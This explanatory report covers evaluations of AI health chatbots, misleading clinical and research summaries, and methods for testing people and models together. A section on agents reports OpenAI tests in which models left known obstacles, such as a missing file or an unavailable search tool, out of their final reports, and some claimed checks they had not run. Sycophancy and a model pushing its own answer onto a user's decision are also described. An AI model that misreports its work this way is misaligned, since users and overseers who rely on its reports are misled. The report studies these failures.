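One test was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. For each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the researchers compared the model's exam score with the results of the people who had used it. The exam score was higher than the users' score for naming a condition in all 30 combinations, and higher than their score for choosing a course of action in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

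This gap is unsurprising, because an exam question supplies all the relevant facts and a short list of answers. The gap would matter less if the exam showed which topics were risky, but the scores on each topic were largely unrelated to how well people did. Some of that mismatch may be noise, because only six questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned a bleed around the brain, too few to measure a model's knowledge of either condition precisely.

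The other test replaced the participants with a language model. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three chatbots about each scenario. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. A developer who relied on these results would have expected nearly twice as many users to name a relevant condition as actually did. For the course of action, the simulated patients scored about the same as the models alone, which suggested that the conversations had not reduced accuracy.

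Simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Bean and colleagues then measured how well the simulated scores predicted the real ones across the ten scenarios. In this table, a slope of 1 means that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real people did too, and a slope of 0 means that the simulated scores did not predict the real ones.

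| Chatbot | Slope for course of action | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The results for the course of action look slightly worse than they are. Simulated scores jumped between 0% and 100% while real scores varied less, which lowers the slope even if both groups found the same scenarios hard. For relevant conditions, simulated and real scores show no sign of a relationship. The estimates are imprecise because each chatbot had only ten scenarios, but they rule out a close match.

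The simulation probably failed because GPT-4o was only acting as if it had no medical knowledge. It could name a relevant condition in 94.7% of these cases when asked directly, and the instruction to act this way may not stop it from mentioning the symptoms that matter. A simulated patient built from records of how people actually describe their symptoms might predict better. Bean and colleagues tried only one model as the patient, with one set of instructions adapted from earlier research.

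### Doctors and medical students

*Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians, found that access to GPT-4 hardly raised doctors' scores, although the model did much better alone. This happened even though doctors know which symptoms matter and so should lose less information when they describe a case. Bean and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that their own result is not only about lay people. But unlike the Oxford participants, who did worse at naming conditions when they used a model, the doctors did no worse with GPT-4.

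Later studies changed how people worked with the model and often found larger benefits, as with the radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning and the Penda clinicians who received automatic advice and coaching. The largest benefit was in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial in which 68 students worked on cases of inflammatory disease, half of them with a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right, compared with none of the others.

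These students seldom found the answer alone, so they had more to gain than Goh's doctors. The Oxford participants also had much to gain, but they did not benefit. The students' training may explain the difference, because they could describe a case in medical terms and recognise a plausible diagnosis even if they could not have thought of it themselves. Nearly all of them had also used language models before. The trial did not separate these explanations, and a model's knowledge may help most with rare diseases.

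### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The Oxford participants used models from 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had since retired the version in the trial and that its current models were significantly better at answering health questions. One of the Oxford researchers replies in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the same problems seem to remain in studies where newer models are used for triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care).

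Neither argument settles the matter. Greater medical knowledge alone would have changed little for GPT-4o's users. If GPT-4o had named a relevant condition every time instead of 94.7% of the time, with everything else unchanged, the share of users who named one would have risen from at most 34.5% to about 36%. Newer models could still help by asking better questions, coping with vague descriptions or giving clearer advice. They could also choose the right course of action more often, an area where GPT-4o had much more room to improve.

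Some newer models still make serious triage errors when tested without human users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied each one in 16 ways. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way researchers put such cases to a model accounts for part of the failure they measure. That caution is reasonable, but it concerns how often the model is right. Neither paper measures what a patient would conclude from the reply.

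Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, of models including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. All the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But they failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions a doctor considers before the facts are complete. Arya Rao, who led the study, said that the models struggle at the start of a case, "when there isn't much information". A patient who types two sentences about a headache gives the model similarly little information.

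### Chatbots that ask questions

A chatbot can draw out information that a user would otherwise leave out by asking questions. According to OpenAI's own data, current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the version in the Oxford trial. Whether this improves the answers depends on what the models ask.

Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, provide the best evidence that interviewing works. Between June 2025 and April 2026, these Google researchers invited American users of the Fitbit app to discuss their real symptoms with a chatbot, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation. The software randomly assigned each of them to one of five versions:

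- An ordinary chatbot, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and left the user to guide the conversation.
- Two versions that asked the standard questions doctors learn for taking a history, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse. One asked a fixed set and the other could skip irrelevant questions.
- Two versions that chose their own questions. One showed a list of possible diagnoses after every message and the other only at the end.

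An answer counted as correct if the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one a clinician had given the user. Each version that interviewed the user was more accurate than the ordinary chatbot, by about 28% on average. The versions that asked doctors' standard questions were right in 77.5% of cases and those that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that chance could explain. Asking questions therefore seems to matter more than how the chatbot chooses them.

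The interviews also gave the chatbot enough information to produce more accurate lists than clinicians did after reading the same conversations. But the clinicians could not ask their own questions, so the comparison does not show that the chatbot would outperform a doctor talking to the patient.

The accuracy figures come from 517 people whose cases clinicians reviewed, chosen from the 1,228 who reported a diagnosis. Some already had that diagnosis when they opened the app and may have described their symptoms accordingly. This would raise the scores of all five versions, so it does not explain why the interviewing versions did better. Most of the roughly 40,000 people who enrolled did not finish a conversation. Longer interviews may have led some people with vague symptoms to quit, which would raise the interviewing versions' scores.

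Breda and colleagues attribute the fall in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from users. By the Oxford figures, that explains at most about half of it. The rest happened after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. *SymptomAI* cannot show whether interviewing helps at that stage, because it scored the chatbot's list and not what the user concluded. A list of five diagnoses might even make the choice harder, since the Oxford participants chose poorly from an average of two.

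Users' opinions are a poor substitute for that missing measurement. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people compared an ordinary chatbot with Wayfinding AI, a chatbot that asks for context before it answers. They found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but did not clearly prefer it for ease of use, efficiency or future searches. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 American adults used a chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians' ratings of the conversations did not correlate significantly with the users' ratings.

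One trial did measure what people learned. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* reports that 2,113 people in China had a consultation, some after lessons from a chatbot and the rest without. Those who took the lessons scored 2.95 on a test of health awareness, and the others scored 2.34. People can evidently learn from a chatbot designed to teach them. But the comparison group had no lessons, so a leaflet might have worked as well. The participants also did not have to diagnose anything.

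There is good evidence that interviewing narrows the gap between what a model can diagnose and what it tells a user, but none of these studies shows that lay users reach the right conclusion more often. A larger trial in China could help show whether they do. According to its registry entry on Syfrah (2025), researchers in Wuhan planned to recruit 6,360 people and completed the study in July 2025, but the entry lists no results. Participants read one of 48 short cases, gave a diagnosis and chose how soon to seek care. They then used either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models, v3 or r1, and answered again. The researchers also tested the models alone, so they could calculate how much worse users did than the models.

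One of the trial's exclusion rules could bias the comparison with search engines. It excluded people in the search group who finished in under three minutes and people in the chatbot group who finished in under six. If people who take longer are more careful, the rule would remove more of the careless participants from the chatbot group and make the chatbot look better than it was.

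## Summaries that are accurate and mislead

A summary can mislead even when everything in it is true, because readers assume that it includes whatever matters. If a summary mentions a patient's cough and raised temperature but omits that she recently stopped taking her heart medicine, her doctor will think of an infection and may never learn about the medicine.

You can find a false summary by comparing each sentence with the source. In December 2024, for example, an Apple feature that condenses phone notifications produced a false headline, under the BBC's name, that a murder suspect had shot himself. To find a misleading summary, you also have to ask what a reader would conclude from it and whether the full source supports that conclusion. This is harder because nothing in the summary shows readers that a sentence is missing, whereas they can look up a sentence they doubt.

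### Two summaries of one chart

Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2024 that clinical summaries need more than accuracy. Language models can condense a patient's notes and medicines into a few lines, and the three think such summaries could replace many of doctors' direct uses of the record, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024). Doctors would welcome this, since records are long and hard to search. But the summaries could reach clinics without FDA review. According to This Week Health's *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy*, the main worry is that summaries of the same record vary, which might change what doctors decide.

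In one of the viewpoint's examples, a model summarising a chest X-ray report wrongly added "fever" to the patient's chills and cough, a single word that makes pneumonia look more likely. But a summary can also lead a doctor towards pneumonia without adding anything.

In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman has been breathless for a week. According to her record, she has a cough, a temperature of 37.9°C, a raised white cell count and haziness at the base of both lungs on an X-ray. She also has heart failure, stopped taking her water tablets eight days ago and has gained 3 kg since.

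| Summary | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A. Woman of 71, breathless for a week, with a cough, a temperature of 37.9°C and a raised white cell count. X-ray shows haziness at both lung bases. History of heart failure. | Pneumonia |
| B. Woman of 71 with heart failure, breathless for a week. Stopped her water tablets eight days ago and has gained 3 kg since. X-ray shows haziness at both lung bases. | Fluid on the lungs from heart failure |

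Both summaries are accurate and mention heart failure, but in A it comes last and reads like background. A doctor who saw only A might order antibiotics and a fluid drip, and the drip could make heart failure worse, while one who saw only B might overlook an infection.

Summary A includes six of the eight facts and summary B includes five. A looks more complete by count, but it leaves out the two facts that best explain why a woman with heart failure got worse this week. She may have both conditions. A better summary would name both possibilities and give the evidence for each.

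The wording of a doctor's request can also bias what the summary includes. If the doctor asks for a summary of "this patient with pneumonia", a model prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with its user, may produce A even if a neutral request would have produced B. According to EHRIntelligence, Goodman wants standards for clinical summaries that include stress tests for sycophancy and for small errors with clinical consequences. She also wants developers to measure harms and benefits in clinics before they release the tools widely. She considers tools that let doctors ask open-ended questions the riskiest, but probably also the most useful.

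### Omissions in hospital discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a summary of the stay for whoever takes over the patient's care. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared doctors' summaries with a language model's for 100 randomly chosen stays of three to six days at UCSF. Two senior doctors from a group of 22 rated each summary without knowing whether a doctor or the model had written it.

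The reviewers rated the model's and the doctors' narratives about equally overall and had no clear preference. They found the model's narratives more concise and coherent but less comprehensive. The model's narratives also contained more errors, an average of 2.9 each compared with 1.8 for the doctors', although the reviewers judged the potential for harm to be low in both.

A hospital that asked only which summary its doctors preferred would therefore have missed the lost information. Shorter summaries leave more out but are easier to read, and the reviewers seem to have weighed the omissions against the readability. The comparison also shows that doctors' own summaries are a flawed standard, since a model that omits a fact may be no worse than a tired doctor who omits the same one.

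The study measured only the summaries' text, so we don't know whether doctors at the next appointment would have made a different decision had they seen the missing facts. The harm ratings are predictions by reviewers who had been asked to look for faults. A doctor who has only the summary is in a weaker position, since finding an omission requires the original record. In the Google DeepMind experiment on fact-checking, people's accuracy changed depending on what they saw of an assistant's output. Selection probably makes a difference in a clinic too, but this evidence doesn't show how large.

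### Google's answer on liver tests

Google's AI Overviews are generated answers that appear above the ordinary search results. In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of the health advice in them. *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) describes one example, an Overview that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called "really dangerous". The advice itself was wrong, so presenting it differently could not have fixed it.

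The liver test example is less clear-cut. When people searched for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", Google's AI Overview gave them a set of numbers. According to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, the Overview did not mention that the values depend on age, sex, ethnicity, medicines and existing illness.

Laboratories usually set a normal range to cover the middle 95% of a group of healthy people. The range therefore depends on who was in the group and on how the laboratory runs the test. Suppose an AI Overview gives 40 as the upper limit for a liver enzyme, while the reader's laboratory uses 33 for men and 25 for women. A woman with a result of 35 would think it was normal, but her laboratory would flag it.

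Even a correct range can falsely reassure people. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a health charity, told the Guardian that someone can have serious liver disease and still get normal results, and that the Overviews did not warn of this. A "liver function test" is a collection of different blood tests, and she also objected that the Overviews listed them in bold, which made it easy to miss that the numbers might not be right for the reader's test.

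Gregory (2026) called the liver information "bogus" in the Guardian's follow-up report, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*. Google's spokesperson said that the company's clinicians had reviewed the Guardian's examples and that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate". Both could be right about the liver ranges, because a range can be correct for one laboratory and wrong for a particular reader. The question also assumes that a single normal range exists. If the numbers matched some laboratory's range, the Overview's statement was true but badly framed. The missing warning about normal results counts as an omission either way.

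The evidence that it harmed anyone is weak, because the experts judged what patients might conclude from the Overviews and did not observe what patients concluded. The risk is still plausible, because a person who types that question into a search engine probably has a test result.

Google removed the Overviews for two searches, the one quoted above and the same question about "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed two days after the Guardian's follow-up that neither search still produced an Overview. Google would not comment on individual removals. It said in a statement, quoted in the title of Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, that it makes general improvements where Overviews miss some context and acts under its policies where appropriate.

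According to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*, slightly reworded searches, such as "lft reference range", could still bring up an Overview. Blocking individual searches is a poor remedy for missing context because people can ask the same question in many ways. An Overview that told readers to use the range on their own laboratory report, and to ask a doctor even if their result was within it, would have fixed both omissions however they worded the search.

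### Research findings that grow in the summary

A liver range may still be a correct number without its context, but when a summary of a medical trial drops the context, the claim itself often becomes broader. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often this happens by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the original abstracts and full articles, which came from leading journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*.

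They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a claim. Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in 62% of the men over 60 who took it.

- A summary can drop the quantity or the group, as in "the drug lowered blood pressure".
- It can change the past tense to the present. "The drug lowers blood pressure" sounds like a general fact, whereas the paper described what happened in one trial.
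- It can turn a finding into advice, such as "doctors should offer the drug to patients with high blood pressure".

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the claims they summarized in 26–73% of cases. These were among the worst of the ten models in the study, so the often-quoted 73% is not typical. In Stuff (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee name Claude as the most accurate model in the study. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but all ten are now well out of date, and the rates for current models could be higher or lower.

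Human summaries of research also overgeneralise, though less often. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the human writers. The ratio of frequencies is smaller than this ratio of odds. If human writers had overgeneralised in 20% of summaries, for example, their odds would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The models' odds would then be 0.25 × 4.85 = 1.21, or about 55% of summaries, which is not quite three times as many.

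Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that models were nearly twice as likely to overgeneralise when asked to avoid inaccuracies as when simply asked for a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee nevertheless suggest that developers build in prompts that encourage cautious language. That suggestion is compatible with the finding if the wording of the prompt matters. "Keep the past tense and name the group studied" gives a model specific instructions that "be accurate" lacks, though developers would have to test whether the more specific prompt works.

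#### True statement or error

The summary is wrong to advise prescribing if the paper gave no such advice. It is also wrong to claim that a trial showed something about all patients when the trial included only men over 60. Leaving out the 62% is different, because the remaining sentence is still true and a reader could learn the rest from the paper.

Summaries that state a trial's result in the present tense are the hardest to classify. "The drug lowers blood pressure" may be true even though it claims more than the trial showed. Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that whether this counts as a mistake depends on what you think summaries are for. Someone who wants the gist of a well-established finding loses little, but a doctor deciding whether to give the drug to a 35-year-old woman needs the detail that the summary removed. It is reasonable to hold a summary to the stricter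 standard the doctor needs when its writer cannot know who will read it.

Scientists use such sentences too, as in "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Linguists call an unquantified statement about a whole category a *generic*, and it allows for exceptions without mentioning them. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, asked laypeople, scientists and language models how they interpreted generics about research. Laypeople interpreted them more broadly than most scientists did, and the models more broadly still. A sentence that a scientist reads correctly can therefore mislead a patient. This may also help explain why models broaden claims, since a model that treats "the drug worked in this trial" and "the drug works" as nearly equivalent may shorten the first to the second.

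### Agents that leave out what went wrong

A clinical or research summary describes a source that existed before the model saw it. When an AI agent carries out a task in many steps and then reports what it did, it is summarising a record that it created itself. The user often reads only the report.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to combine twelve monthly sales files and add up the year, but the March file is missing. The agent combines the other eleven, removes duplicate entries and checks the arithmetic. It reports these steps accurately and gives a total of £1.1 million across the files, but doesn't mention that March is missing. If sales were £100,000 every month, the real total is £1.2 million. A manager who compares the report with last year's £1.2 million will conclude that sales fell by 8%, when they did not change. The accurate list of completed work makes the total look more trustworthy.

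OpenAI found omissions of this kind in the two models it released in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's safety report, which describes the models as "more likely to omit known obstacles". Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeats a headline that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but points out that the headline does not give the baseline, which matters because doubling a rate of 1% would be much less serious than doubling a rate of 20%.

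OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave models a task that would normally require a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. They counted how often the final message failed to acknowledge this. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to do so in 77.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%, both at maximum reasoning effort. An answer from memory may be correct, but the user will probably assume it rests on current sources.

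In another test in the same document, models working on coding tasks sometimes reported actions or checks they had not carried out. These false reports may affect the user in the same way as omissions. But they contradict the agent's log, which omissions don't, so an automatic comparison could catch them.

These rates come from tasks that OpenAI chose or designed to provoke the behaviour, so they overstate how often it happens in ordinary use. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' real coding tasks and used another model to flag misbehaviour. That model flagged GPT-6 Astra for minor problems in 13.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.5%. Those figures include overstated success and concealed uncertainty, but also many other kinds of problem, so the rate for omissions alone was lower.

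#### What the added instructions changed

OpenAI says that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions in the GPT-6.2 models. The tests of GPT-6 Astra also left out the standard instructions that all of OpenAI's products include to prevent misleading reports, because the company wanted to measure how the model behaves without such instructions.

Most Codex users will therefore see fewer omissions than the tests suggest. A company that builds its own product on the same model may not include such instructions, and its users could see more omissions. Encouragingly, a few sentences of instruction help here, even though asking for accuracy backfired in the study of research summaries. They may help because "report anything that stopped you" specifies what to include.

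#### Model or interface

OpenAI treats the omission as a fault of the model. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the test "Blocker Deception", and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) places the test directly after the heading on deceptive interactions with users. On this view, the report is part of the model's output, so a report that hides a known obstacle is defective before anyone reads it, and the interface cannot display the missing fact.

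But the report is also part of the interface, because it comes between the work and the person who acts on it. The fixed-output test from the start of this report supports this view. If you leave the combined sales file unchanged but add the sentence "the March file was missing", the manager will probably not conclude that sales fell.

The measurements suggest that both the model and the product around it matter. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra behaved very differently when given the same broken search tool, and the GPT-6.2 models omitted less when Codex gave them extra instructions. When a model writes its own presentation, the two influences can't be fully separated, and a developer who assigns the problem to only one team will probably leave part of it unsolved.

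Calling a misleading summary deception makes a claim about why the model wrote it, which the user doesn't need to settle. The manager with the wrong sales total is equally misled whether the agent hid the missing file or thought it unimportant. The difference matters to developers, though, because an agent that hides things on purpose might also find ways around their instructions.

The software that runs an agent could do some of the reporting itself. It already records every command and every error, so it could print a list of files not found and tools not available beneath the agent's own report. This would have worked for the missing March file and the broken search tool, however the model described its work. But agents run into many harmless errors and solve most of them. A user who gets forty lines of failed commands after every task will soon stop reading them, as the doctors at UCSF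 did with their pop-ups. To keep the list short, something has to decide which obstacles still affect the result, and for a long task that will probably be another model.

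## Testing the person and the model together

To find out whether an agent's report will mislead its readers, someone has to show it to people and check what they decide. An *interaction evaluation* scores the decisions of people using a system as well as the system's output.

Most published measures do not assess how the user interacts with a model's output. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures proposed for checking AI systems against ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. Of these, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% the user's interaction with the output. (The shares add up to more than 100% because one measure can cover several parts.) The main search covered papers up to August 2023, and the balance may have shifted since.

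Even the 25.4% figure probably overstates how often researchers check what people decide, because 81 of the 201 interaction measures concern trust. People can trust a system that doesn't help them, as GPT-4o's users in the Oxford trial seem to have done.

System cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models, can have the same gap. For example, OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 models measure how often the final message hides an obstacle, not how often a reader then reaches the wrong conclusion. The company could measure this by giving people the same messages and asking them whether the work was complete. Some safety tests already account for the user. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests of whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon are in essence tests of a human-AI team. Similar methods could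 measure how much a model helps a patient choose where to seek care.

### A fixed-output protocol

The Vanderbilt trial kept the suicide model's output the same and changed only the display. Any organisation with a decision-support tool can run a similar experiment:

1. Collect a few hundred outputs from the finished product, with its normal settings.
2. Have experts establish the right answer for each case before any participant sees it.
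3. Make sure the collection includes errors the tool has really made, since otherwise the test can't show whether people catch them.
4. Build two displays that differ in one respect, such as whether a warning opens by itself, and put identical outputs in both.
5. Randomly assign participants to one display, the other, or no advice at all.
6. Let them decide under working conditions, with the usual time pressure and the usual number of other alerts.
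7. For each display, calculate how often people decide rightly when the tool is right (*f*) and when it is wrong (*o*).

Recording whether participants opened the advice and what they remember of it also helps explain a low *f*. Someone who never saw a warning needs a different remedy from someone who read it and disagreed.

The first step matters because a product can give different answers from the model inside it. Developers usually test a model through its API, the connection that lets other software send it prompts. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and through the chat window. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adding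 publicly circulated versions of the products' hidden instructions to the API prompts did not reliably close the gap. Companies don't disclose exactly which version of a model answers in the chat window, so the study may partly be comparing slightly different models. Even so, a developer who relies on API tests may misjudge how accurate the finished tool is.

The last step keeps *f* and *o* separate because a display can improve the average and still be worse. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, and the two displays produce these results:

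| | f | o | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 59% |
| Display B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 67% |

Display B looks eight points better because, per 100 decisions, it prevents nine cases in which people reject good advice and adds one in which they fail to correct the tool's error. But display A is safer if failing to correct an error does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting good advice. An organisation should agree on the ratio between these harms before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that favours the display it already has.

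### How many decisions a test needs

The number of decisions depends mainly on the size of the difference the test has to detect. Suppose the old display has an *f* of 60% and the designer hopes the new one will raise it to 70%. By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of decisions needed in each group is then

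n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.70 and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. This gives

n = [1.96 × 0.675 + 0.84 × 0.671]² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 356

The same formula gives very different answers for other comparisons:

| Change to detect | Decisions per group |
|---|---|
| 4% to 42%, the difference between the Vanderbilt displays | About 20 |
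| 60% to 70% | 356 |
| 60% to 65% | About 1,470 |
| 2% to 1%, the fall in treatment failures that the 2026 Kenyan trial was designed to detect | About 2,320 |

A hospital could therefore detect a very bad display in an afternoon, but detecting a modest improvement takes a proper study.

These figures assume that the decisions are independent, but ten decisions by one nurse are correlated, because a cautious nurse will be cautious in all ten. If each person makes *m* decisions and the correlation between them is *r*, the total number of decisions must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 680 decisions from 68 people instead of 356 from 36.

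Measuring *o* is harder than measuring *f*, because a good tool makes few errors. If the tool is right 90% of the time and cases arrive in their natural proportions, each group needs 3,560 decisions to include 356 in which the tool is wrong. If researchers include enough errors that the tool is wrong in half of the cases, each group needs only 712 decisions. But participants may then notice that the tool is unreliable and stop trusting it, which would make *o* look better and *f* worse than in ordinary use. Giving each person only a few cases, without telling them who was right, reduces this problem. However, a test that short can't measure how people behave after a year with a tool that is almost always right, when automation bias is probably at its worst.

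### Tests of whole conversations

The protocol suits a chatbot less well, because the output depends on what the user types. Researchers can hold a finished answer constant and vary its presentation, but this doesn't capture the information that users leave out. To study those omissions, they have to let people talk to the model.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tests the person and the model together on 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. Participants answered some questions alone and others after chatting with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and received a small bonus for each right answer. The researchers also gave each question directly to the models 50 times.

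GPT-4o alone was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama alone. When people used the models, the gap shrank to nine points, or to five if they had tried the question themselves first. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. People with Llama did about as well as Llama alone, because they sometimes caught its mistakes, which offset the accuracy lost to their vaguer questions. A company choosing between these models on benchmark scores would greatly overestimate how much better its users would do with GPT-4o.

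The scores for individual questions did not match well either. The correlation between a model's accuracy alone and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. If both had measured the same thing, it would have been around 0.9. But people caused only part of the mismatch. When the researchers made the models answer with a single letter, as many benchmarks do, the models' scores differed from the users' by 21 points on average. When they let the models answer freely, the difference fell to ten. A developer can therefore remove about half of the error by testing the model the way people use it, without recruiting anyone.

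*Centaur evaluations* also score people and AI together. The name comes from a position paper by Haupt and Brynjolfsson, which *UpBench* (2025) summarises as a call to test humans and AI systems solving tasks together, instead of AI systems alone. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Haupt and Brynjolfsson also suggest permanent leaderboards and randomised trials that vary what goes into the team. *CentaurEval* (2025) applies the idea to programming by comparing people alone, AI alone and both together. Its records show that the most successful participants worked out their approach with the AI instead of only handing it tasks. Such a test can show whether a team achieves something that neither member could alone, but researchers must also vary the interface to learn which part of it helped.

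#### Harms that build up

Some harms, such as emotional dependence, can develop over weeks even if every reply passes a safety test. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) discuss these harms in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*. They object that most evaluations look at one reply at a time, treat all users as alike and measure what the model does instead of its effect on people. For example, a test can detect manipulative language in a reply without showing whether the language changed anyone's mind.

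One proposal is for researchers to start from what users are trying to do, state how a model's behaviour could affect them, and then measure that effect. Company chat logs are the most realistic source of data, but they rarely show what someone did after the chat. Experiments can show cause and effect, but they cost more.

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues proposed a broader approach, called sociotechnical evaluation, with three layers: what the system can do, what happens when people use it, and what happens to society when many people do. The second layer covers the failures in this history of screens, alerts and chatbots. The third could reveal effects that no trial of individual users would detect, such as thousands of clinics missing the same disease because they use the same summary tool.

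Simulating users costs less than testing real people. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues did this in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, released in October 2026. They tested ten models in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns, with Claude Sonnet 5 playing the user. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the models against 809 criteria describing behaviour that experts consider good or bad for people. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%.

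In one conversation, the simulated user was choosing between two jobs. GPT-5.6 Terra first offered a way to compare them, but when the user grew impatient, it replied, "Turn down this offer." It later said it had sounded too certain. A test of only the first or last reply would have missed this.

ImpactBench can show that a model tends to take over a decision, but it did not measure anyone's decisions, so it can't show that a person would let the model do so. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that passing a test of support for independence does not show that users become more independent. They also designed the conversations to put the models under pressure, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. Outside experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but they considered only 20 of 33 sets of example conversations adequate tests of the behaviour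 in question. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones.

Field trials measure what happens to real people, but they can leave the cause unclear. In Kenya, AI Consult improved clinicians' decisions without a clear effect on patients' recovery, and the researchers could not tell exactly where the benefit had gone. This table compares the methods by the losses they can detect:

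| Test | User gives too little information | User does not see, understand or believe the answer | User does not act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of the model alone | No | No | No |
| Simulated conversations, such as ImpactBench | Partly | No | No |
| Fixed-output experiment | No | Yes | Only if it takes place during real work |
| People in live conversations, such as ChatBench | Yes | Yes | No |
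| Field trial | Yes | Yes | Yes, but often without showing which loss occurred |

### Usability tests of medical devices

Makers of medical devices have tested people and machines together for years. The international standard IEC 62366-1 describes the process. The manufacturer first sets out who will use the device and where, then lists the mistakes that could hurt someone. It tests early designs with a few users and fixes what goes wrong. Finally, it tests the finished design with people like the intended users, in realistic conditions.

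The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors focuses on *critical tasks*, those in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and recommends testing at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Observers record errors and near misses, then ask the participants what happened. The manufacturer has to redesign the device or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

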